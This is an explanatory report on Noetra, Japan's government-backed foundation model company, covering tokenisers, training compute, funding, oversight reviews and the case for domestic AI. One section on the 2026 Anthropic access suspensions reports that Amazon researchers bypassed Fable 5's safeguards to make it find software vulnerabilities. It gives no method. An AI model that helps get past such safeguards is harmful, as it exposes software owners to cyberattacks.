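# Japan AI Foundation Model Development (Noetra) and Earlier Japanese Language Models

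## What is a foundation model, and when does one count as Japanese?

In April 2026 SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony set up a company, Japan AI Foundation Model Development, to give Japan its own AI model. On 30 June the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) selected the company, by then renamed Noetra, for support of up to 1 trillion yen, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Japanese companies and research institutes had already been building such models for some years, often with state money. Their record is the best available guide to what Noetra can do with much more funding.

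A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which people then use to build more specific systems. A language model is a foundation model that reads and writes text. A multimodal model also handles images, video or sound. Noetra's task is to move from multimodal models to "physical AI", which perceives and acts in the physical world, as in robots, factories and vehicles.

METI sets Japan's industrial policy and pays for the programme. It gives the money as a grant to NEDO, the state research-funding agency under it, and NEDO contracts companies to do the work, according to METI's evaluation plan for the programme, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026). AIST, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, leads the exploratory research and has lent engineers to Noetra, according to NEC's announcement, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D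 for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026).

### From text to a working model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The program that cuts text into tokens is the tokeniser, and the developer needs one before training can start. *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?* (Passaglia, 2023) explains byte pair encoding, the method behind OpenAI's tokenisers. The list begins with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches the length the developer wants, which was roughly 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

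Pretraining comes next. The model consists of numbers called parameters (or weights), which start at random values if the model is trained from scratch. The training program feeds in text, computes the model's probability for every possible next token, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) details how LLM-jp, a research group around Japan's National Institute of Informatics, pretrained two models from scratch on 10.5 trillion tokens each. The group had collected only about 645 billion Japanese tokens. Sampling every source in proportion to its size would have made the training text 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. After trying 13 mixtures on a test model, the group chose one that draws more heavily on Japanese web pages and on edited sources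 such as books and encyclopedias. By the weights listed in the report, this raised the Japanese share to about 16%.

The group then ran a stage it calls mid-training, on another 1.26 trillion tokens. Half of these came from the earlier text and half from a new collection made up mostly of questions with worked answers. This stage also extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens.

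Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. LLM-jp did it in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with a line of reasoning and a final answer. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained using a score for each, but LLM-jp did not.

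An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer lets others download. Anyone with enough hardware can run it or train it further, though the licence may set conditions. LLM-jp-4 uses the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Liu and colleagues point out that Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 impose naming rules on models trained with Llama's materials or outputs, and further conditions above a certain number of users.

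The headline number of parameters can mislead about cost. LLM-jp's larger model is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into separate blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, in this case 8 of 128. It has 32.14 billion parameters, of which 3.83 billion are active on any one token. The smaller model is dense, so all 8.59 billion of its parameters work on every token. Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a simple rule:

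training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out the corrections takes about four more operations per active parameter, which brings the total to six. Pretraining LLM-jp's mixture-of-experts model therefore takes 6 × 3.83 billion × 10.5 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The dense model takes 5.4 × 10²³, more than twice as many, although it has only about a quarter of the total parameters.

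That figure covers one successful run. For each of its 13 trial mixtures, LLM-jp trained a 7.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. By the same rule, the trials together took another 2.4 × 10²³ operations, as many as the whole pretraining of the mixture of experts.

### Why Japanese can take more tokens

A tokeniser suits the kind of text its developer built it from. The English word "dog" and the character 犬 ("dog") each take up three bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text. Passaglia found that GPT-4's tokeniser turns "dog" into one token but 犬 into three, one per byte, and inferred that English must have dominated the sample used to build the vocabulary. *OpenAI 言語モデルごとのエンコーディング一覧*, a list of OpenAI's encodings, shows that the company's older tokenisers split the five-character word こんにちは ("hello") into six tokens: こ, ん, に, two fragments of ち, and は. A later tokeniser has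 one token for the whole word.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short self-introduction in 20 languages. The Japanese version, which opens こんにちは、私の名前はGPT-4oです ("Hello, my name is GPT-4o"), took 37 tokens with the previous tokeniser and 26 with the new one, against 27 and 24 for the English. That nearly closes the gap, but a greeting is about the easiest text one could pick. Castillo's *Japanese is the most expensive language in terms of input tokens* (2025) reports that, with the newer tokeniser, a Japanese translation of a passage from an essay took 767 tokens and the English original took 432, a difference of 77%. The exact figure should not carry much weight because it comes from one translation of one passage.

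The extra tokens cost money where providers charge by the token. They also slow the output, because a model writes one token at a time. Passaglia put GPT-4 at about twice the price and half the speed in Japanese. The extra tokens also take up more of the context window. *RakutenAI-7B* (2024), which describes a Japanese model that Rakuten built on one from the French company Mistral, reports that Mistral's tokeniser averaged less than one Japanese character per token. Since the number of tokens is a factor in the compute rule, an inefficient tokeniser also increases the compute needed to train on the same Japanese text.

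It is less clear whether needing more tokens also makes the answers worse. On a machine-translated exam that OpenAI used to test GPT-4 in 2023, the model scored 85.5% in English, 79.9% in Japanese and 81.4% in Greek, although Greek needed far more tokens than Japanese. When Liu and colleagues tried long tokens that run across the spaces between words, the text needed fewer tokens but scores on tasks fell.

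A developer that trains from scratch can build its tokeniser for the languages it wants to serve. LLM-jp took about 18% of its tokeniser's sample from Japanese and allowed a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. A developer that starts from a foreign model has to extend that model's vocabulary. Rakuten added about 16,000 tokens to Mistral's. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) explains that the developers of Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama 2, added 11,176 tokens and gave each one the average of the values that Llama 2 had for its pieces. Further training then has to make the new tokens useful. This method can work well. Smith, Dakhran and Cabrera (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, used it to cut the number of tokens needed for Hindi and Vietnamese text by more than half and recovered the original model's quality.

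### Degrees of "domestic"

One developer can continue training another's model, so a company in California or Hangzhou may have done most of the training for a model with a Japanese name. Most models called "domestic" fit one of four cases.

| What the Japanese developer does | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains a model from scratch in Japan | On a foreign developer's weights and their licence, and on its choice of data and tokeniser | On foreign chips, and often on foreign designs, software and machine-written training data |
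| Continues the pretraining of a foreign open-weight model | On the foreign company's servers and prices; in part, on its coverage of Japanese | On the base model's licence, design and original data, and on the release of better bases later |
| Only post-trains a foreign open-weight model | On the foreign company's servers and prices, and on its decisions about how the model behaves | As with continued pretraining, and also on the base model's knowledge of Japanese and usually its tokeniser |
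| Runs a service that routes requests to foreign models | On any single foreign supplier, if the service can switch | On foreign companies' continued permission, prices and terms for every request |

PLaMo Translate, a translation model from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, is an example of training from scratch, according to the Japanese government. The digital minister said in December 2025 that it was not based on a foreign model and that all the work from design to training took place in Japan. The remarks appear in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), which explains how the agency, the body in charge of government digital services, chose models for officials to use.

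Even training from scratch can involve a good deal of foreign material. LLM-jp-4's dense model follows the design of Llama 2, and its mixture-of-experts model follows that of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. LLM-jp used Qwen3-32B to grade 450,000 web pages for educational value, then used the grades to train a filter for its English web text. It also used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to rewrite mathematical pages and practice questions. LLM-jp-4 uses OpenAI's chat format as well, and LLM-jp had to replace a default line that identified the model as ChatGPT.

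These dependencies do not give a foreign company much control over the finished model. LLM-jp used only models with open-source licences to make its data. It rejected Llama, Claude and OpenAI's closed models because their terms restrict what others may do with the outputs or leave this unclear. Chips are a harder problem, because every new generation of models needs more of them. LLM-jp trained on Nvidia H200 processors. Noetra plans a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors, and NEC expects the centre to start operating in June 2028.

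With continued pretraining, the Japanese developer holds a copy of the weights and can run the model on its own machines, so the original company cannot switch it off. But if that company stops publishing weights for new models, or attaches worse terms to them, the developer has to stay with an ageing model or move to another foreign one. A developer that only post-trains a foreign model is just as dependent and gains less, because post-training usually involves far less text than pretraining and is a poor way to add knowledge of Japanese law, history or business. Continued pretraining and post-training are not sharply distinct, and some projects do both.

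A service that passes requests on to foreign models gives its users immediate access to the best systems on the market, and its operator can change suppliers but has no weights of its own to fall back on. The nearest public example is Gennai, the Japanese government's AI service for officials. According to the Digital Agency (2026), its chat function ran on Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova models in February 2026, while its translation function ran PLaMo Translate inside the government's cloud and sent no data outside it. Both functions had a Japanese interface, but only translation would have kept working if the foreign suppliers had withdrawn.

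Officials apply "domestic" to more than one of these degrees. When the Digital Agency invited developers to offer language models for Gennai, it asked for models that Japanese companies or research institutes had developed in Japan. Applicants had to state whether they had trained their model from scratch or used another model, but either was allowed. Customer Cloud (2026), one of the seven successful applicants, listed among the winners Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, which KDDI and ELYZA built on the American model Llama. Where a model runs is a separate matter. According to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, three of the seven run on the cloud of a Japanese company, Sakura.

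NEDO's funding has been just as broad. Under a single programme, it funded Preferred Networks to train a model of up to 30 billion parameters from scratch, ABEJA to continue pretraining existing models, and Fujitsu to choose an existing model and train it for logical reasoning.

METI asks for a 国産 ("domestically produced") foundation model in the programme that Noetra won, but does not define the word in its evaluation plan. Under the plan, the first model should match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, and the programme should provide the trained weights of at least one model to Japanese developers and users in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. If those weights are good enough, a company that now adapts Llama or Qwen could adapt a Japanese model instead, and would no longer need the foreign licence or have to pay for pretraining itself.

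## What did SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony set up in April 2026?

The four companies founded Japan AI Foundation Model Development while NEDO was taking bids for METI's programme, from 24 March to noon on 22 April 2026. Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* gave one of the first accounts of the company on 12 April, citing unnamed sources. Each founder held a stake of more than 10%, and several other firms were negotiating to become minority shareholders. The sources expected engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks to take part, and said the company would bid for NEDO's support, which Jiji Press put at 1 trillion yen over five years.

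### From the bid to the launch

NEDO accepted only bids for the whole programme. It had divided the work into three parts:

- a model with general abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and following instructions
- the extension of that model to images, video, sound and information about physical space
- methods for adapting the model to physical AI and testing it there

Each part has a development track for building the model and supplying it to users, and an exploratory track in which research institutes in Japan and abroad work on techniques that could improve it. A bidder therefore needed a company that could run a very large engineering project and an institution that could organise research. In the winning bid, Noetra took on the development and AIST took on the research.

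NEDO also told its judges to check whether the developers had enough experience of training foundation models from scratch, combining different kinds of data and running large numbers of AI processors. A company a few weeks old could meet that criterion only with other organisations' staff. NEDO encouraged this by also having the judges consider whether good engineers could take part regardless of their current employer and whether outsiders could join midway. The criterion about training from scratch covers the staff's experience, however, and does not require the new model itself to start from random weights.

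Under the timetable, a panel of outside experts would deliberate in late May and NEDO's own committee in mid-June. NEDO kept the deliberations private and announced the result on 30 June. It selected a single project, on core technology for physical AI, to be carried out by AIST and Noetra. The list of winners gives Noetra's former name beside the new one.

The programme, which the government now called FRONTia, was publicly launched in Tokyo on 16 July. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in a video message that the launch was the first step towards foundation models for physical AI, according to GENIAC (2026). (GENIAC is an older METI and NEDO programme that has supported Japanese model developers since February 2024, chiefly with computing power.) Takaichi also forecast 80 trillion yen of public and private investment across physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. FRONTia's trillion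 yen would be a little over 1% of that total.

### Who owns Noetra and who does the work

On the day of the launch, NEC, Noetra and the other founders announced the start of full-scale research and said that 44 companies and organisations had invested. The announcement names only 42 "major participating companies", and some press accounts give other totals.

Most of the companies on the list are industrial, including the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, the machine-tool makers DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, and three steel companies. The list also includes banks, insurers and several companies that have built AI models, among them Fujitsu, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. Neither Toyota nor NTT, the telecommunications group with its own family of language models, is on the list.

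The manufacturers are possible customers and sources of data for the project. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, published on the day of the selection, describes a plan to improve the model every year with data from manufacturers and other companies. The founders' announcement does not commit any investor to providing data, and it does not give the size of the investments or the shares they bought. If the sources were right about their stakes, the four founders together held more than 40% in April, but the later investments may have diluted this.

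SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, promised computing infrastructure and other resources. NEC's Takayuki Morita offered experience of building models from scratch, and wants to develop specialised models on top of Noetra's. Sony and Honda spoke more about uses, with Sony naming entertainment and semiconductors and Honda naming vehicles and robots. All four are core members of Noetra, and they and other participants lend it engineers.

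Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president and chief executive, previously ran the subsidiary that develops SoftBank's language models. In July, Tamba called the venture a "last chance" for Japan in an interview reported in TNW's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026).

Technical direction comes largely from Preferred Networks, one of the 44 investors and a much smaller company than any of the four founders. Its co-founder and chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, leads model development at Noetra and directs the joint research project for NEDO, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). The company is also lending engineers from the team behind PLaMo, including the team's head, Daisuke Tanaka. (The announcement is dated 16 June but mentions the selection of 30 June, so it probably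 dates from 16 July.)

METI and the project's directors described the organisation in more detail at a workshop on 17 July. GENIAC (2026) reports that Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers on the development track in fiscal 2026. It would first recruit and train people as a group, then assign them to four departments. These are for language models, "omnimodal" models (which handle text, images, video and sound together), world models (which represent physical surroundings well enough to predict how they will change) and strategic research.

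AIST's exploratory track has five research areas, each with its own director:

| Research area | Director | What the researchers want to develop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara, Preferred Networks and Noetra | Models that learn from limited data and keep learning after their first training |
| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri, Noetra | Images and video that obey physical laws, generated from a description in words |
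| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe, Carnegie Mellon University | Models that handle speech, surrounding sounds, music and signals from the body |
| Robots and digital twins | Yukiyasu Domae, AIST | Robots that work with people, using a model that turns images and instructions into movements |
| Agents | Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon University | Groups of AI agents that cooperate, and agents that work out what a user needs without being told |

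Okanohara and Ijiri hold posts on both tracks, which should help research results reach the model. Watanabe and Neubig work at an American university. NEDO wanted this kind of link because, it said, research by Japanese companies alone might reach a limit.

### The money and what the state gets for it

METI's evaluation plan of 13 April and Jiji Press's report of the selection both list a fiscal 2026 budget of 387.3 billion yen. Another page of the METI plan lists 378.3 billion yen, and NEDO's call for proposals capped any one bid at 383.4 billion yen. METI and NEDO do not explain the differences, which are less than 3%.

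The trillion yen is much less firm, because NEDO's call sets no fixed sum for the five years. Bidders had to estimate their needs up to fiscal 2030, and NEDO treats those estimates as provisional. The first contract runs only to March 2028, and each year's money depends on the national budget and a review. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported support of about 6 billion US dollars, which is roughly the same amount. If the total reaches a trillion yen, fiscal 2026 would account for 39% of it, and the other four years would average about 153 billion yen.

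In its basic plan for the programme, NEDO explains why it is commissioning the work instead of leaving it to the market. A competitive model needs so many processors at the start that no private company in Japan could easily pay for them alone. Demand is also hard to predict, because a foreign government's export controls could suddenly create or remove the need for a Japanese model.

NEDO will hold the intellectual property from the development track. Under a Japanese rule similar to America's Bayh-Dole Act, a contractor can normally keep the patents and other rights that arise from state-funded research. NEDO chose not to apply that rule here and drew up special terms, so that no single company has a monopoly and businesses across Japan can use the model as shared infrastructure. The 44 investors therefore own shares in the developer, but a state agency holds the rights to its main product.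 The usual rule still applies to the exploratory track, so researchers there can keep their rights.

NEDO also wants the trained weights to reach users early. According to its summary of the winning project, Noetra will release them within Japan while the project is still running. Ordinary open-weight releases are not limited to one country. The founders' announcement says only that Noetra will make its models available "externally" in stages, as research and practical use progress. None of these documents includes a licence. The licence terms will determine whether a Japanese company could, for example, adapt the model and sell the result abroad.

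The programme is also part of Japan's green transition (GX) policy, and companies that take the money accept obligations under that policy. A large emitter must set a 2030 target for its own emissions and those from the energy it buys, and report its progress every year with an outside check. If it misses the target, it must buy emission credits or publish its reasons. Companies that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in fiscal 2022 can propose other measures. Noetra did not exist in 2022, so it presumably qualifies for this lighter treatment. Every participant must also measure how much the project itself reduces emissions.

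The connection between a robot model and carbon dioxide is indirect. METI expects AI to make factories, transport and buildings more efficient, and wants the model itself to use little power. Its goal is to contribute to a cut of about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. METI reached that number by multiplying Japan's emissions in fiscal 2023 by reductions that it derived from reports by the International Energy Agency:

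340 million × 9.6% (industry) + 190 million × 4.0% (transport) + 310 million × 6.8% (buildings) ≈ 61 million tonnes

The percentages cover AI use in general. Japan could reach the full 60 million tonnes with foreign models, and the calculation does not include how much Noetra's models would add.

### What Noetra has to deliver

Noetra's roadmap and the state's goals for the model both use Japanese fiscal years, which end in March, so "fiscal 2028" lasts until March 2029 and "fiscal 2030" until March 2031.

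| Deadline | Noetra's roadmap | Goals of METI and NEDO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2027 (end of fiscal 2026) | First stage of a reasoning model for AI agents and work with language, with advanced Japanese | Match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use |
| March 2029 (end of fiscal 2028) | An omnimodal model for text, images, video and sound | A model that reasons about all of these and produces synthetic data for training other models |
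| March 2031 (end of fiscal 2030) | "Real-world Native AI", which understands space and physical properties | A model that also reasons about physical space, as a basis for companies' physical AI |

Under METI's plan, the first model only has to match open models already in use. In April, a day before the plan was published, the unnamed sources had told Jiji Press that the new company aimed to overtake American and Chinese firms. After the first stage, the model is to handle more kinds of data and reason more deeply, "step by step". This is a sensible order for a new team, but it means the first model would give a Japanese company a domestic supplier and perhaps better performance in Japanese, and might be no more capable in general than the models it can already use.

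It is also unclear how good the first model must be. METI does not name the open models it has in mind, and companies switch to newer ones as they appear, so a model that matched the usual choice of April 2026 could be well behind by March 2027. METI let the panel that judged the bids choose the tests and scores for fiscal 2026, and later committees will choose those for fiscal 2028. NEDO expects to use established tests of knowledge and reasoning. It found no settled measure for multimodal models, so its committees will revise the targets every year.

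The middle goal, for March 2029, includes making Noetra's model good enough to supply synthetic data. This is training material that a model generates, such as questions with worked answers or invented scenes from a factory. A company could use it to train a small model for one machine without collecting every example itself. NEDO wants Japanese developers to have this data during the last two years of the project, before the final version of Noetra's model is ready.

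METI requires new weights every fiscal year, which means at least five releases. This is the easiest target to check, because the weights are either available or not. METI also wants leading AI conferences to accept 30 papers from the project's joint research in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028. It plans to record how much private investment the project attracts, but has not yet set a target.

The target is for 80% of Japanese companies putting physical AI into practice to be using the model by fiscal 2030. METI counts only companies that receive a certain amount of state support. Its definition of use is broad, and includes building a specialised model on Noetra's or developing something with synthetic data from it. METI could raise the figure by requiring companies to use the model in order to receive support, so a high figure would show that the model had spread but would be weak evidence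 that companies preferred it to a foreign one. The choices of companies without state support would be better evidence, but the target excludes those companies.

The goal for 2040 is more than 30% of the world market for AI robots. METI uses a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey of about 60 trillion yen for physical AI as a whole, and sets the Japanese share at about 20 trillion yen. It will measure the sales and market share of Japanese companies, whichever model their robots run on. Fanuc could therefore help meet the target with an American model, and Japan could miss it even if Noetra built an excellent model, because Japanese robot makers could lose ground for other reasons. The government also wants 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, a goal METI presented at the launch. This too is a goal for the whole country, to which FRONTia is supposed to contribute.

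### How the state can change course

METI plans quarterly check-ins and more demanding "stage-gate" reviews, which the project must pass to receive more money. At the check-ins, outside experts look at progress, risks and developments elsewhere, and can suggest changes. At the stage gates, they judge the past half-year's results and whether further spending is justified. One stage gate comes before METI requests the next year's budget, and another before it pays out the money.

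NEDO's rules require a stage-gate review every fiscal year from 2026. A committee of outside experts tests the model whose weights Noetra is providing, compares it with work in Japan and abroad, and decides whether the project should continue. NEDO can also raise or cut the budget or rewrite the goals. METI organises a governing board that ranks above the committee. NEDO will evaluate the project more broadly in fiscal 2028 and again when it ends.

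These are real powers on paper. There is a good case for revising the targets annually, since fixed targets in a five-year AI plan would soon be out of date. But the bodies that revise the targets also help decide whether Noetra has met them, so they could lower a target that proved too hard. METI has promised to publish the results of the stage-gate reviews, apart from confidential matters. Their usefulness to outsiders will depend on whether METI publishes the scores and names the models it used for comparison.

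### Press reports and the official record

Early press reports said that the new company would employ about 100 engineers and build a model with a trillion parameters. The headcount matches the official staffing plan that Ijiri presented at the July workshop, though that plan covers one fiscal year and includes researchers as well as engineers.

The trillion-parameter aim does not appear in METI's evaluation plan, NEDO's basic plan, call for proposals or project summary, or the founders' announcement, none of which gives a parameter count. Okanohara mentioned "scaling up" as a challenge at the workshop, but GENIAC's account gives no model size. Noetra may still be aiming for a trillion parameters, but as of early December 2026 the only source was an unconfirmed press report, and no public target in the programme depended on that size.

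Even if the trillion-parameter figure were confirmed, the scale of the project would remain unclear. If Noetra trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, as LLM-jp did, a dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule. A mixture of experts of the same total size, with the same active share as LLM-jp's (about 12%), would need 7.5 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth as many. A plan for computing power, training data and active parameters would be a better guide to Noetra's ambitions than the total parameter count.

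Press accounts also disagree about when the first model is due. On 22 July, TNW wrote that it was "more than a year away". That could be true of the omnimodal model, but Noetra plans to deliver the reasoning model in phases from fiscal 2026, and METI wants the first weights by the end of March 2027, eight months after TNW's article. MT Newswires' headline, "Noetra Launches Japan-Made Multimodal AI Model for Robotics", could lead readers to think the model already existed in July, but the article reports only the start of research.

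Noetra appears to have released no model by early December 2026. It was not yet late, because NEDO had planned to sign the contracts in late August, which would leave about seven months for the first release. Noetra's planned computing centre will not open until 2028, so the company has to build its first models on processors that other Japanese providers already operate.

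## Why does Japan want foundation models of its own?

Officials give five main reasons, most of them in NEDO's basic plan of March 2026 and its summary of the winning project.

- A foreign company or government could cut off access. NEDO doubts that supply is secure while Japan's specialised models are built on foreign ones.
- Japan should protect its industrial data. Physical AI will have to learn from Japanese factories and other workplaces, and NEDO wants a domestic model that Japan can "use with confidence" for this.
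- Payments for foreign models add to the "digital deficit", the gap between what Japan pays other countries for digital services and what it earns from them.
- Foreign developers could end up deciding how much power Japanese AI uses, since their business plans and their countries' energy supplies influence how they design models.
- A model for Japan should have an advanced command of Japanese. NEDO lists this among the abilities it expects from Noetra's model, though its basic plan does not mention the Japanese language.

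TNW reported that the state is paying for the programme with green transition bonds, which partly explains why the power argument is prominent. NEDO also cites the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. Under that plan, the government is to develop and use energy-efficient foundation models to help make Japan "a nation built on new technology" (新技術立国) and to support the green transition.

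A Japanese company can also address these concerns by running a foreign open-weight model on its own machines, or by paying a supplier to run a closed model in a data centre in Japan. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights.

| Concern | Foreign open-weight model on the company's own machines | Closed foreign model in a data centre in Japan | What training from scratch in Japan adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
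| Loss of access | The company's copy keeps working, but new versions may stop coming | Almost no protection | New versions that do not depend on a foreign release |
| Industrial data | Stays with the company | Stays in Japan, but may pass through a foreign supplier's hands | Little, because a Japanese developer can also train a foreign open-weight model on the data |
| Payments abroad | Usually no fee for the model | Fees still go to the foreign supplier | Little |
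| Power use | The company chooses the model's size and the hardware | The supplier decides | Control over the model's basic design |
| Japanese language and institutions | Further training can improve both | Depends on the supplier | Control over all the training data |

### Two waits for American permission

Japanese banks and officials twice had to wait in 2026 for access to a leading American model. In April the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Because criminals could use it for cyberattacks, Anthropic at first gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). No Japanese company was among them. According to The Star's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026), the newspaper Nikkei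 reported in mid-May that Japan's three largest banks would be the first Japanese companies to get access, and that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had probably told them so during a visit to Japan.

Japan got access to Anthropic's model on 2 June, when the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, thanked the American side for honouring a commitment between the two finance ministries, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Japan had needed talks between governments to get a private company's model.

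The second wait began ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

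The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). American organisations had priority for Mythos 5. The government approved a group of them on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working on access for partners in other countries. According to Fortune (2026), the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

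The practical damage in Japan seems to have been small. On 16 June Katayama said that Japan had only been setting up its tests of Mythos, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". Katayama was more worried that the three days of public release had increased the risk of attacks. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, the minister also said that Washington had not yet given Japan a precise official explanation, and that if the US had a say over what information was released, it would be enough for Japan to receive it "on a most-favored basis".

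Katayama's fallback was a second American supplier. Japan already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the minister planned to raise Japan's concerns with the company's chief technology officer, who was in the country that day. Katayama also hoped to speed up tests with an unnamed company that was still giving Japan limited access. Switching suppliers would work if the US government restricted one company's models, but a wider order could cover every American company's models.

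The law firm Greenberg Traurig regards the June order as an escalation in American export controls on AI. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A data centre in Japan would not have protected customers from the order, which applied to people rather than places. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also lost access.

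NEDO had anticipated something like the June order three months earlier, when it cited foreign trade controls in the basic plan. The order therefore supports an argument officials had already made, but it did not prompt the programme.

### How far downloaded weights protect a user

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, gave Asia Times the example of a manufacturer that uses a foreign AI to control its production line. If a change in foreign law or international affairs suddenly restricted the AI, "the factory's lines could be shut down". That could happen if the factory sent each request to a foreign company's servers. A manufacturer can already prevent such a stoppage by downloading a foreign model's weights and running the model on site.

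A Japanese company that has already downloaded a version of Qwen can keep using it, but it might not get the weights of later versions. Alibaba could decide not to release them, or the Chinese government could restrict their export, much as the US government restricted access to Fable 5.

Noetra would be useful if both American and Chinese developers stopped publishing good weights, or attached terms that Japanese companies could not accept. It would be less useful in a repeat of June 2026, when Japan's banks wanted Mythos because attackers might soon have something equally capable. An older or weaker model would not be enough for that purpose. The first Noetra model only has to match open models already in common use, which Japanese companies can download now. To replace a restricted leading model, a Noetra model would have to be nearly as good as the best in the world.

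A domestic programme gives Japan engineers who know how to train a large model from scratch, which it cannot get by downloading foreign models. NEDO's stated aims include securing Japan's ability to develop generative AI. If foreign releases stopped, a country with such a team could continue from its last model without first having to learn how to train one. The value of this ability is hard to estimate, and it falls if the team disperses when the funding ends.

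### Keeping factory data in Japan

Manufacturers have good reason to be careful with remote services. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that this had "real costs" in its dealings with customers. A factory's data might include camera images of an unreleased product or machine settings that competitors would like to copy. Even if the data is stored in Japan, a foreign supplier may still be able to read it.

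The company can solve this problem by running an open-weight model from any country on its own machines, because the weights are numbers in a file and do not send anything to the developer. It can also train the model further on its own data without sharing that data with anyone.

The harder problem is training one model on data from many companies. A robot maker might learn a lot from the welding or assembly records of 40 other manufacturers, but those manufacturers would have to trust whoever collected the records. A Japanese company with a public contract and many of those manufacturers as shareholders may be more likely to win that trust than an American or Chinese one. However, it could continue training a foreign open-weight model on the same data instead of training a new one from scratch.

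Keeping the data in Japan does not by itself protect it from Japanese competitors. Asia Times points out that Noetra will have to combine critical industrial data without exposing its members' trade secrets. Models can reproduce parts of their training data, and Noetra is supposed to release its weights to users across the country. A company that contributes its most valuable records would want to know how much of that data a rival could extract from the model.

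### The digital deficit

Japan's digital deficit reached a record 6.65 trillion yen in 2024, more than three times its level in 2014, according to *Japan's trade deficit for digital service rose to record ¥6.6 trillion* (2025). The deficit is what Japan pays abroad for services such as cloud computing, online advertising, and music and video distribution, minus what it earns from digital exports, including licence fees for anime. *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns* reports that the Ministry of Finance and the Bank of Japan forecast that the deficit would again exceed 6 trillion yen in 2025.

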